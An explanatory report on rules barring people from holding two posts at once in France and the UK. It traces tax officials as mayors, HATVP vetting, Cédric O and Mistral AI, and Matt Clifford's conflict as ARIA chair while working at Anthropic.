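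In its answer to Durieux, the government accepted that the ban went too far. It acknowledged that the ban severely limited some civil servants' right to hold elected office and stopped many councils from choosing people with valuable professional experience. Durieux had suggested limiting the ban to the area where the official worked, provided the official could not ask for a transfer out of that area while in office.

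A law of 28 November 1990 adopted the first half of Durieux's suggestion. It limited the ban to staff whose administration dealt with communal accounts or taxes, and to communes that their own office covered. A surveyor in one corner of a département could now be mayor in the opposite corner, which the old rule had prohibited. The current article has no equivalent of Durieux's condition about transfers, so an official who changes office while serving as mayor may end up in one that covers the commune.

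#### Small communes ask for more

Many French communes have only a few hundred inhabitants, and deputies repeatedly asked for a looser rule there. In *Question écrite n° 18530* (1994), the deputy Charles Fevre argued that volunteers were hard to find in such communes and that no skills should go to waste. The ministry answered that the 1990 law had already softened the ban and that going further would call the ban's basic principles into question.

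Caillaud (2007), in *Question écrite n° 118744*, and Weber (2007), in *Question écrite n° 122352*, renewed the request for a ban that varied with a commune's population. Their questions, asked two months apart, concerned tax inspectors who wanted to be *adjoints*. They used almost the same words, which suggests a shared draft. None of these deputies said how many communes had failed to find a mayor because of the rule, so the size of the problem is unclear. The article still has no population threshold.

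The government had a good reason to refuse an exemption for small communes. A tax inspector's conflict of interest is no smaller there, since in a village of 300 people an inspector who was also mayor would know most of the taxpayers by name. French law does make exceptions for small communes in other cases, such as letting serving soldiers sit on the councils of communes with fewer than 9,000 inhabitants.

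Parliament has repealed a similar ban for volunteer firefighters. From 2002 until November 2021, a volunteer could not be mayor of a commune of 3,500 people or more, or *adjoint* in one of more than 5,000, if he or she served there. The reason was that a mayor directs rescue operations in the commune and cannot do so while also fighting the fire. According to the ministry's answer to the deputy Pierre Morel-À-L'Huissier, in *Exercice d'un mandat local par un sapeur-pompier volontaire*, mayors rarely had to do both at once. The ban also fitted badly with fire services organised across a whole département, since it was unclear whether a volunteer had to stop work in one commune or everywhere. Volunteers still may not be voting members of the board that runs their département's fire service, as AMF 29 notes.

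### Judging by the work and not the job title

The 1990 wording leaves the courts to decide which jobs count. In 2006 the deputy Yvan Lachaud asked in *Question écrite n° 101712* whether the ban applied to customs officers, who also belong to the finance ministry. The interior ministry replied in March 2007 that incompatibilities are limited to those the law lists and that courts interpret them strictly. An election court judges each case by the duties the person actually carries out, so nobody can draw up a complete list of barred job titles in advance.

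For customs, this means the ban applies only to some officers. The ministry thought that officers who calculate, collect or check taxes that go partly to communes could not be mayors where the article applied. An officer who searches lorries for drugs could presumably stand and serve. But the ministry was predicting what a court would do, since no customs case had yet come up.

The rule is harder to evade because it depends on the work people actually do, so an employer cannot avoid it by renaming a post. But people in borderline jobs may not know whether it covers them until after they have won election. The parliamentary ban uses a closed list, which is clearer in advance but easier to evade.

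In *Question écrite n° 93236* (2010), Bernard Derosier, a deputy from northern France, pointed out a problem with the territorial limit. The government was merging tax offices, and because a merged office covers more communes, officials could become barred from serving as mayor without any change in their work. He wanted the test to be whether the official could really influence the commune's affairs. He also complained that courts applied the rule to staff of every grade. Applying it to every grade is compatible with strict interpretation, because the article makes no exception for junior staff.

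The interior ministry replied in March 2011 that such bans must remain exceptional because they restrict public freedoms, and that only parliament can create them. It repeated that judges consider officials' actual responsibilities rather than their job titles. On the mergers, it suggested only that an upcoming bill on local elections might be a chance to review the rules.

### What happens to a tax official who becomes mayor

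In one of the rulings in the answer to Brune, dated 15 December 1972, the Conseil d'État held that a central inspector of the *cadastre* could not be mayor or *adjoint* of Saint-Jean-de-Védas, a commune near Montpellier. Under the wording of the time, it was enough that the inspector belonged to a finance administration in that département. Today, the inspector's work would probably still be of the kind the rule covers, because the *cadastre* is used to assess property tax. But the inspector could now serve if his or her office did not cover Saint-Jean-de-Védas and the post was not senior enough for the wider bans.

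According to a note from the Préfecture de l'Aude, a tax official's election as mayor is valid at first, and the conflict ends as soon as the official leaves the tax job. No automatic deadline forces the official to choose. If the conflict existed before the election, only an election court can act on it, and only if a private citizen or the prefect challenges the result in time. If nobody does, the official can serve as mayor and keep the tax job.

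When someone brings a challenge, the court looks at the official's situation on the day it rules. An official who has resigned from the tax office by then may stay mayor. The same applies on appeal. In a case from Oloron-Sainte-Marie, an administrative tribunal had ruled against an elected official, but the conflict ended before the appeal was decided, and the Conseil d'État overturned the ruling on 17 May 1972.

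An official who still holds both posts loses the office of mayor but keeps the tax job. The official should also be able to remain an ordinary councillor, since the article bars only mayors and *adjoints*. The Aude note gives two different dates for when the loss takes effect, the day the official receives the decision and the day of the final ruling. The 2026 circular supports the later date, since under it a mayor's functions end once a judgment annulling the election is final. The council then has to elect a new mayor and new *adjoints*, so *adjoints* with no conflict of their own can also lose their posts.

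Other French incompatibility rules take effect faster. A mayor who becomes president of a regional council immediately and automatically stops being mayor. A senior police officer who wins a council seat has ten days to choose between the two, and is treated as having chosen the police job if they don't. Members of parliament have thirty days. The rule for tax officials is enforced only if someone brings a challenge, and that person has to know both the rule and the mayor's day job.

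AMF 29 lists article L2122-5 among the rules that applied on 1 January 2026. But in March 2026, the Ministère de l'aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation issued a circular to guide prefects through that month's municipal elections, and its section on incompatibilities for mayors and *adjoints* does not mention the article.

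## French limits on combining public office with a company post

French law has rules for combining a public post with a private one, as an AI company employee on an oversight body would, and they vary with the public post. They are separate from the bans on deputies and tax officials serving as mayors, which concern two public posts. Ministers may have no other job. Members of parliament may work for companies but may not run certain kinds of them. Civil servants need permission for most outside work. Senior people who move between government and a company, in either direction, must also consult an ethics authority, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP).

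### Ministers

Article 23 of the 1958 Constitution, reproduced in *Titre III et titre IV de la Constitution de 1958*, bars members of the government from also sitting in parliament, holding a national post representing a profession, holding any public job or doing any professional work. A minister therefore cannot work for an AI developer, even part-time, whether or not the ministry deals with AI.

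A Sénat report from the 1967–68 session gives both the checking and workload reasons for the article. It argues that a member of parliament who joins the government should leave the assembly that will supervise it, and that a minister's work is absorbing enough to exclude any other activity. *Amendement n° CL4*, which the deputy Gouffier Valente proposed and later withdrew, similarly explains the ban on professional work as a way to keep ministers available and independent.

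The article restricts private jobs more strictly than local office. A government answer on the Assemblée nationale website acknowledges that ministers face looser limits than members of parliament on local posts, but stricter ones on professional work. *Amendement n° CL23* (Morel-À-L'Huissier, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2024) would have barred ministers from the local offices that members of parliament may not hold, but it failed.

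A minister who breaches article 23 does not automatically lose office. In October 2024 the Conseil d’État ruled on a request by associations to annul a decree because of the article. It said that a minister who also holds a seat in parliament loses the seat, and that the Constitution does not make an incompatibility a ground for ending a minister's appointment. A minister who secretly kept a company job would presumably stay in office too, unless the prime minister or the criminal courts intervened.

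### Members of parliament who run companies

Members of parliament may keep private jobs, but article LO 146 of the electoral code bars them from top posts in some companies, including head of the company, chair of the board and managing director. Most of the companies covered depend on the state or could benefit from influence in parliament. They include companies that receive subsidies or similar advantages from a public body, unless a general law grants these automatically. They also include companies whose work is intended specifically for the state or requires a permit that officials can refuse at their discretion. The article also covers financial companies that raise money from the public, property developers, companies part-owned by public authorities, and consultancies that mainly advise any of these kinds of company.

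Most AI developers would probably fall outside the article's list of companies. They sell to any customer, so their services are not intended specifically for the state, and the EU's AI Act does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. A subsidy negotiated for one developer's data centre could bring that company within the list. The article therefore depends on how a company earns its money, not on who inspects it, which is what matters if the aim is to stop officials from checking their own company.

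A Sénat report from the 1994–95 session covers two other articles, which restrict advisory work. LO 146-1 barred members from starting consultancy work during their parliamentary term, but did not apply to those who were already consultants when elected. LO 149 restricted members who practised as lawyers.

#### Serge Dassault's holding company

Serge Dassault became a senator for Essonne, south of Paris, in 2004. He also chaired and ran Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault, the family holding company, whose best-known business builds fighter jets for the French air force. On 23 December 2004, the Constitutional Council ruled on his position. The file accompanying the Council's *Décision n° 2018-40 I* (2018), a later case about another member, reproduces the main paragraphs of that ruling.

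One entry in LO 146 covered companies more than half owned by the kinds of company on the list. Dassault's firm owned shares in companies of those kinds. The Council held that the entry did not mention firms that owned such shares, so it did not cover his post. The entry therefore applied to subsidiaries but not to their parent companies. A subsidiary's manager would have had to choose between the job and a seat in parliament, but the entry did not require this of the head of the whole group.

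The Council also considered only his situation on the day of its decision, so a member can end a conflict by resigning before the ruling. A tax official who becomes mayor can do the same.

Parliament later closed the gap, and by 2018 the list included companies that exercise effective control over most of the other kinds. But a member may still hold shares in a company on the list and collect the dividends, provided he or she does not run it. The last sentence of the article extends the ban to anyone who runs a company in practice, "directly or through an intermediary", so an owner cannot avoid it by appointing a relative as chair and continuing to give the orders. A rule of this kind would not bar an AI developer's former employee who still held its shares from an oversight post.

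The Council reads the list of companies strictly, but it looks at the facts when it decides whether an organisation is a company. In 2006 it treated an association in which the deputy Jacques Pélissard held a post as a business. The association advised local authorities on public services, but it charged fees in a competitive market and paid VAT and corporation tax. In 2008 the Council held that the deputy Pierre Morange could not chair a public development body, even unpaid, because another article bars deputies from non-elected public posts.

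Few disputes reach the Constitutional Council, because the leadership of each house, its *bureau*, examines members' outside activities first. The Council can rule only if the bureau has expressed doubt. Marcel Dassault, a deputy for Oise, asked for a ruling in 1976 after two other deputies had raised his case with the bureau. The bureau merely noted his request, and the Council declined to decide because the bureau had taken no position. In 2018 the Council declined to rule on a request from the deputy Olivier Becht because the bureau had found no problem. Members of parliament therefore largely control whether the Council can rule on their colleagues' outside jobs. An oversight body whose board policed its own members' company ties would have the same weakness.

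### How HATVP vets moves between government and companies

HATVP is an independent public authority created by a 2013 transparency law. It checks the declarations of wealth and interests that politicians and senior officials file. It also reviews people from companies before they take certain government posts, officials who want to start or take over a business while keeping their public job, and politicians and officials who leave for a company. According to HATVP's *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026), about 15,000 people come under this part of its work.

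Of the three groups, only officials who start a business hold a public office and a company post at the same time. French civil servants must in principle devote themselves to their public post, and the civil service code lists the exceptions. An official who wants to start a company needs a superior's permission. HATVP reviews the plan if the official is senior, or if the superior still has serious doubts after consulting the office's ethics adviser. In 2025, HATVP issued ten opinions on such plans under the code. It allowed all of them on conditions, except for requests that were inadmissible or outside its remit. It has no authority over ordinary side jobs.

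#### The criminal offence

Two articles of the criminal code form the background to HATVP's work. Article 432-12 applies to people in office and covers, among other things, officials who supervise a company in which they have an interest that could compromise their impartiality. Under this article, an inspector who tested an AI developer's models while on its payroll could already be committing a crime.

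Article 432-13 applies after people leave. It forbids former ministers and officials to work for, advise or invest in a private company if, in the previous three years, their public duties included certain acts towards it:

- supervising or controlling the company
- signing a contract with it, or giving an opinion on one
- proposing decisions about its operations to the competent authority, or giving an opinion on them

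The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. The ban also covers any company that shares at least 30% of its capital with the original company or has an exclusive contract with it. The article's wording covers dealings with a particular company, so a minister who negotiated a law for a whole industry would not seem to have committed the listed acts towards any individual company in it.

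HATVP assesses the risk of an offence rather than deciding guilt. The Conseil d'État (2025) explained in a ruling of 6 June that the purpose is to keep both the official and the administration from facing an accusation. In a 2025 case, HATVP found a criminal risk when an official who monitored a transport company's public contracts and handled some of its compensation claims wanted to join a company in the same group. A public tester who moved to a developer whose models they had examined would be in much the same position, at least if a court accepted that testing by agreement counts as control.

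#### Ethics, conditions and deadlines

HATVP also asks whether the move would cast doubt on how the person did the public job or on the independence of the office they are leaving. The 2013 law defines a conflict of interest as interference between interests that could influence, "or appear to influence", the impartial exercise of a function. In 2025 HATVP reviewed the case of a ministerial adviser responsible for the professions and the self-employed who wanted to join the dominant trade organisation in personal services. It saw a threat to the administration's neutrality because the organisation had close ties to the ministers and their advisers. Since 2024 HATVP has also looked for foreign influence when former ministers and some other public figures move to companies.

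HATVP, the French transparency authority, can clear a move, clear it with conditions or refuse it. When someone leaves public office for a company, the conditions usually forbid contact with former colleagues, often for three years. When someone arrives from a company, the conditions usually require recusal from matters involving the old employer, which works as a look-back rule. HATVP has fifteen days to decide on an appointment and two months to decide on a departure. If it does not decide in time, the move is lawful.

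HATVP (2026) counted 641 opinions on moves in 2025. The percentages below leave out the 30 requests that it set aside without examining them.

| Type of move in 2025 | Opinions | Cleared | Cleared on conditions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a company into government | 238 | 26.8% | 73.2% | none |
| From government to a company | 369 | 16.5% | 78.6% | 4.9% |
| Former ministers among those leaving | 30 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
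| All opinions | 641 | 20.3% | 76.7% | 3% |

HATVP (2025) reported a similar rate for 2024, when 95.5% of its 639 opinions allowed the move. In 2025 it refused about 18 people, all of whom planned to join a company. The rules may prevent more moves than the refusals alone, because nobody counts the officials who dropped a plan rather than ask.

Of the 238 opinions on people arriving from companies, 232 concerned the personal staff of ministers or the president. HATVP reviews these appointments mostly because such advisers work close to power. It imposed conditions on nearly three in four and refused none, which suggests that France treats a past company job as something to manage with conditions.

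The conditions bind both the official and the administration, but HATVP has few ways to check whether people follow them. It can ask the person for explanations and documents, but no law lets it demand information from the new employer or the old office, so in 2025 it set up a small team to search public sources. It also lost a sanction in January 2025, when the Constitutional Council struck down a rule against recruiting people to public posts if they had skipped the check or ignored its result.

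In 2025 HATVP held that it could review civil servants seconded to private organisations, which would cover a French official seconded to an AI developer. But it declined to review a former minister's plan to join the foundation of the energy company Engie, because the foundation sells nothing and so is not a business. A former minister who joined a charity funded by an AI developer might escape review for the same reason.

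### Cédric O and Mistral AI

Cédric O advised the president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, then was France's junior minister for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. He co-founded Mistral AI, a French AI developer, which began in April 2023. He took shares in it through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. His ministerial and company roles never overlapped, so article 23 of the Constitution did not apply.

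He had asked HATVP about the consultancy in good time. His first request is dated 16 May 2022, days before he left office, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) cleared the plan on four conditions:

- He could not work for, advise or invest in a company towards which he had carried out any of the acts in article 432-13 during the previous three years.
- He could not do paid work for the ministries he had worked with, in most cases until 20 May 2025.
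- He could not approach those ministries, as a lobbyist or otherwise, until the same dates.
- He could not approach ministers who had served alongside him, or certain former advisers, until three years after they had stopped working together.

The first condition did not stop him from investing in Mistral because the company did not exist while he was a minister, so he could not have supervised it or signed a contract with it. HATVP had seen that digital companies were the likely problem. It urged particular caution with them and suggested that he consult it before taking a client or a stake in the sector over the next three years, but this advice was not binding.

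Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that HATVP had forbidden him to own shares in technology companies. The 2022 opinion does not contain a ban that broad.

#### What critics said

In December 2023 the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly raised O's case in the Senate, accusing him of using his influence to weaken France's position on the EU's AI Act to the benefit of American technology giants (Sénat, 2023). Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, replied that HATVP was responsible for checking former ministers' conflicts of interest and that private interests had not dictated France's position. Morin-Desailly then said that O had not declared Mistral to HATVP, which had earlier opposed his recruitment by the IT company Atos.

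Whether O had to declare Mistral is harder to settle than she suggested. The 2022 opinion covered a consultancy that might take stakes in companies, and required a fresh request for any new professional activity within three years. His defenders can argue that Nopeunteo's stake was part of the activity HATVP had already cleared, while his critics can argue that co-founding a company and advising it on public affairs was a new activity. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) shows that he did consult it that autumn about another role, a board seat at Artefact, a data and AI consultancy.

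Another difficulty is that the contact ban covered French ministries, ministers and advisers, but not the EU institutions, where negotiators were settling the AI Act, or the French president, who is not a member of the government. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 with O in charge of EU relations, and O was known to have Emmanuel Macron's ear. He could therefore have lobbied on the law that mattered most to Mistral without breaking any condition, provided he stayed away from the ministries.

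In June 2024 HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on Cédric O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). It cleared two more of his plans later that year. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) let him join the board of Solocal, a digital services company, and *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) let him head a new education company of which he would own 49.5%. Both opinions repeated the contact bans, and neither mentions Mistral. In the September opinion, HATVP also warned him that if a new activity carried a risk of foreign influence, he would have to consult it for five years after leaving office instead of three.

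#### What he answered

O gave his account under oath on 13 May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, said she understood that his position had shifted during EU negotiations that he began as a minister and ended at Mistral. He replied that she was confusing different laws, and that he had closed the talks on the EU's rules for online platforms and digital markets while still in government. Discussion of the AI Act had also begun by then, he said, but the provisions he objected to, on large general-purpose models, appeared only in September 2023. He added that his views had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and offered to send her past quotations.

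Corporate Europe Observatory quoted O as saying, while he was a minister, that "we need more regulation", which seems to contradict his objection to regulating AI models. The two are consistent if he meant online platforms, since he still praises the laws on those. He also told the inquiry that he regretted the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, including products for children, although those rules would not help his own education company. This supports his account that he objects to regulating the models themselves and not their uses. He still had a conflict of interest, because he owned part of Mistral, which builds such models.

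The campaign group cited a press estimate that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million. HATVP's conditions did not require him to sell the shares and could not have stopped him from arguing publicly for rules that would raise their value.

### Company staff on the government's AI committee

O was also one of the government's advisers on AI. Élisabeth Borne, prime minister until January 2024, set up an expert committee on generative AI. Its members included O, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Meta, Google, Renault and the software company Dassault Systèmes, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A biography from the Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre, describes O in the present tense as a co-founder of Mistral, a board member of Artefact and a member of the national committee. These people held company posts and a public role at the same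 time. None of O's moves that HATVP reviewed involved holding both at once.

According to an Assemblée nationale record, the government asked the committee to adapt the national AI strategy. The committee could not fine a company or inspect a model. The concern about staff overseeing their own company is therefore weaker here than for the EU AI Office, and the government had an obvious reason to invite people who build the technology. But a national strategy affects how much public money goes to AI and how strictly the state regulates it, and developers have a large stake in both. Morin-Desailly complained that O and others on the committee accused the CNIL, the French data protection authority that regulates companies like theirs, of holding back innovation.

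Recusal would have been little use on such a committee. A member from Mistral could leave the room for a decision about a grant to Mistral, but a recommendation on regulating AI models concerns every developer on the committee. An incompatibility rule would have worked, but the committee would have lost Mensch and the others altogether. Governments that want to hear from developers can invite them to give evidence instead of giving them a seat.

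Barrot told the Senate that HATVP handled conflicts of interest among former ministers. That was true of O, but Mensch had never been a minister, and a committee seat does not make its holder a member of a minister's staff. In a 2026 hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy asked HATVP's president whether the rules on moves between government and companies suited a strategic technology sector where regulation was new and there was a real risk that people would reuse inside information. In each of its opinions on O, HATVP reminded him that he may never use or disclose confidential information from his time in office. It has no equivalent power over a company executive who learns the government's plans by sitting on a government committee.

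## A UK agency chair who joined Anthropic

For about two months in autumn 2026, Matt Clifford chaired a British public agency while working as a senior executive at Anthropic. Arthur Mensch had similarly combined a company job with a role on the French AI committee. Unlike in Mensch's case, officials had assessed the overlap beforehand and allowed it, provided that Clifford stayed out of decisions that could benefit the company. Clifford announced his resignation five days after his Anthropic job became public.

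### What the agency does

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research and does not regulate AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) describes it as "designed to fund high-risk, high-reward scientific research". By the time ARIA announced Kathleen Fisher as its next chief executive, it had launched nine programmes, "spanning AI safety to synthetic biology", and committed more than £400 million.

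One reason to bar people from holding two posts is that they could end up checking their own employer. That reason is weaker here than at the AI Security Institute (AISI), because ARIA's chair does not judge Anthropic's models. But while Clifford worked for Anthropic, he chaired an agency that was its customer. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers.

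He had been ARIA's first chair since July 2022. He also wrote the government's AI action plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America as part of a policy team of 70. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes the job as full-time. The role meant representing Anthropic to the government that had appointed him to ARIA.

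### From 31 July to the resignation

The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), gave the dates in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Commons science committee chair. Officials at the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which had only just become responsible for ARIA, learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. The government had dismantled the technology ministry that month, and some of its functions had still not been permanently assigned to a department in September, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

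The officials applied the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies. The code requires board members to declare any private interest, including a close relative's, that may conflict, or appear to conflict, with their public duties. Officials then decide what to do about it. ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) similarly states that conflicts depend "on the particular facts of each case". The closed list in the French electoral code leaves officials much less to decide.

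In August the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, agreed safeguards that would allow Clifford to stay. Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any matters involving the company and that ARIA's executives would keep control of procurement and programme spending, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

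In a House of Commons letter to the AI minister two days later, Onwurah called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests taxpayers' money in research that often involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would stop commercially valuable information from leaking.

Clifford decided on 6 September to step down and announced it the next day, saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told a critic on X that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts can be true, since MPs can put pressure on someone without asking him to resign. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

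### The August safeguards and the transition terms

Clifford's conflict of interest did not change when he resigned, but the terms for his last two months were much stricter. McDonald's letter only summarises the August safeguards but gives the later ones in full, so the August agreement may have contained more than the table shows.

| | August safeguards | Transition terms, until 6 November |
|---|---|---|
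| Recusal | Clifford stays out of decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic. | He stays out of discussions as well as decisions, including on funding, that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefit Anthropic. |
| Confidentiality | Nobody may use information from his role as chair to Anthropic's advantage. | The same applies, and he must keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA must also take care over what it shares about Anthropic and the AI sector. |
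| Partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic | The summary mentions no ban. | ARIA may not agree any, and Clifford may not see papers about possible ones. |
| Publicity and fundraising | The summary mentions no rule. | He may not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile, or appear to. |
| Anthropic's public positions | The summary mentions no rule. | He considers whether any could seem to conflict with his duties as chair, and raises concerns early. |
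| Monitoring | The department keeps the safeguards under review. | ARIA reports to the department every fortnight on any use of the safeguards, and its chief executive briefs the whole board. |

Unlike the other restrictions, the ban on partnerships applies to ARIA rather than Clifford. It is also the easiest to enforce, since a signed agreement leaves a record. The agency had to forgo any new deal with one of the leading AI companies for two months because of its chair's other job, and a longer ban would have been a greater burden.

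The later recusal terms are broader in one respect, because they clearly cover a decision that might help Anthropic without naming it, such as funding a particular kind of AI research. They also cover discussions, which matters because a chair can steer a meeting and then abstain. But the word "disproportionate" leaves room for argument, since the chair would seem to be allowed to take part in a decision that helped every large AI developer equally.

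The confidentiality terms are the hardest to check, because nobody could easily tell whether what Clifford learned at ARIA had influenced his advice at Anthropic. The fortnightly reports would record when he stepped aside, but probably not when he should have and did not.

McDonald did not say that the August safeguards had been inadequate. He expressed confidence in the later ones and asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the new department handles conflicts of interest.

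### How much of the chair's work recusal would have removed

Recusal might have kept Clifford out of very few formal decisions. As a non-executive chair, he did not run the agency from day to day. Anthropic told the news site Sifted that he neither took part in nor saw ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. ARIA's executives handled these behind an "ethical wall", a barrier to keep information from him, and used outside lawyers. If the only conflict was over a software licence, he could have done nearly all his work as chair.

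ARIA's AI research is a larger part of the job. A chair who cannot discuss decisions that might favour Anthropic may have to leave the meeting when the board considers a new programme on AI safety, or how much of the budget should go to AI. How often this happened is unknown, because the government does not appear to have published the fortnightly reports.

Even work that seems unrelated to AI could matter to Anthropic. Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that the chair could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. He listed four start-ups that Anthropic had bought in 2026, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. If Anthropic buys biotech firms, the synthetic biology programme may also pose a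 conflict of interest.

The day after Clifford's announcement, Paul Drayson, a former science minister, told a House of Lords committee that ARIA's American investment partners might become "acquisition partners" who took its best ideas out of Britain. Fisher replied that she did not see this as a huge risk, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). The chair is responsible for ARIA's overall strategy, including questions like this one. An executive of an American company that buys start-ups has an interest in the outcome, but it is unclear whether either set of terms would have required him to leave the room.

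Recusal also fits badly with the chair's power over appointments, because the executives on the other side of the ethical wall may owe their jobs to the chair. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, the chair appoints ARIA's executive members after consulting the other non-executives. The minister chose only the first chief executive. Later appointments need the minister's consent, but the minister can refuse only on grounds of national security, and so could not block a candidate merely for being close to Anthropic.

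No board can recuse its chair from supervising the agency as a whole. Saxton Bampfylde's notice of Clifford's appointment, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announces Ilan Gur and Matt Clifford*, calls the chair "the steward for ARIA's effective governance". That role includes making sure ARIA handles conflicts of interest properly, and the most important conflict was Clifford's own.

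### Whether a conflict can be too large for recusal

The government and Anthropic had reasonable grounds to think recusal would be enough. ARIA has no authority over AI companies, its executives make its purchases, and Clifford declared the job a month before it became public. British public bodies also expect their part-time chairs to do other work. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists him as a director of Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, and as the prime minister's representative for that year's AI safety summit. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

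Onwurah did not dispute those points but asked whether recusal could ever be too weak a remedy. McDonald replied that officials had considered whether safeguards could reduce the conflicts "sufficiently for him to continue serving". Some conflicts would presumably fail that test, but he did not say which ones, or what counted as sufficient. The next chair to receive a similar offer could tell little from his letter about whether it was acceptable.

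The Business and Trade Committee also put similar questions to Reynolds. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, asked what criteria officials had used and how far they had considered how the arrangement would look to the public. He also asked the government to publish its assessments and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and large technology companies. He requested an answer by 11 September. In a letter to Onwurah a week after that deadline, McDonald gave the dates and the safeguards but not the criteria, and promised a review only of BIST's own processes.

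Publishing an assessment would have been unusual. The UK government's *Non-executive board member declaration of interests process*, which covers departments' own boards but not ARIA's, tells officials to record whether a conflict is actual, potential or perceived, and not to publish that judgement. Officials may be franker in private, but MPs cannot tell whether the department had considered the objections they raised within days.

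It is also unclear who agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic said it had agreed the terms with both ARIA and the ministry, but Fisher told the Lords committee that ARIA "did not have a role in that decision". She may have meant the decision to let him stay, with ARIA involved only in the practical details. She added that it was essential for the chair not to have a conflict that impeded the agency.

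By early December 2026, a month after Clifford was due to leave, the government did not appear to have named a successor or given Onwurah a direct answer to her question about recusal.

### Ian Hogarth's terms at the AI Security Institute

The government had taken a stricter approach to Ian Hogarth in June 2023, when he became chair of the taskforce that grew into AISI. He held stakes in several AI companies, including Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out what he agreed with the department's permanent secretary.

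He could not hold investments directly related to the institute's work, so he gave up his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera and arranged to make no personal gain from his investment in Stability AI. He also gave up his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had not required it.

He sold the shares at their value on the date he became chair. If a stake was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and had tripled by the time he sold it, he would still have received £100,000. Without this term, he could have profited from any rise in an AI company's value between his appointment and the sale, including a rise his own institute had helped cause.

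Hogarth could keep his main job as a partner in the investment firm Plural. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, or in the institute's purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest. He also promised not to share non-public information he gained as chair.

Two of these terms, recusal and confidentiality, resemble Clifford's. The main difference is divestment, which worked for Hogarth because his conflict came mostly from things he could sell. Clifford's conflict came from his employment. Selling shares does not remove an executive's salary, manager or duty to promote the company, so the only complete remedy was to leave one of the posts. McDonald's letter does not mention Clifford's pay or any shares he may have had in Anthropic.

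Stricter terms make sense for Hogarth because AISI tests Anthropic's models. But the public also knew more about his finances than about Clifford's. In 2023, ARIA's register left out personal shareholdings, which board members had disclosed privately. Hogarth's published terms showed what he had given up and what he had kept.

### Staff on loan to the AI department

Conflicts can also arise below the level of agency chair, through secondment. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology had sent senior staff to work in the department that developed AI policy. Faculty had also placed someone there.

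In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to their old job. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Those rules are designed for officials who leave the office when they change employer, but this one kept the same colleagues and presumably the same access.

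None of the three organisations builds frontier models, so these were not cases of a developer's employee supervising the developer. But the Blair Institute tries to influence policy, and one of its employees was helping to make it. Recusal would help as little here as on the French AI committee, because the employer has an interest in the whole programme. An incompatibility rule would be simple to apply. The official could return to government only by resigning from the institute, and the department would have to pay the salary if the institute had been paying it.

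### What an incompatibility rule would have done

Suppose British law had barred anyone working for an AI developer from chairing ARIA, and had copied the French rule that gives a deputy who wins an incompatible office thirty days to leave the older post. Clifford's older post was the chair, so if he started work at Anthropic on the day of the announcement, he would have had thirty days from then to leave ARIA.

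| Date in 2026 | What happened | With an incompatibility rule |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learned of the job. | Clifford could still accept it, but everyone would know that he had to leave ARIA. The search for a successor could begin. |
| August | The department agreed safeguards so that he could stay. | It would need safeguards only for a short handover. |
| 2 September | The job became public. | The thirty days would start, and the announcement could include his departure from ARIA. |
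| 4 September | Onwurah objected. | She could question the handover, but the law would already have settled whether he could stay. |
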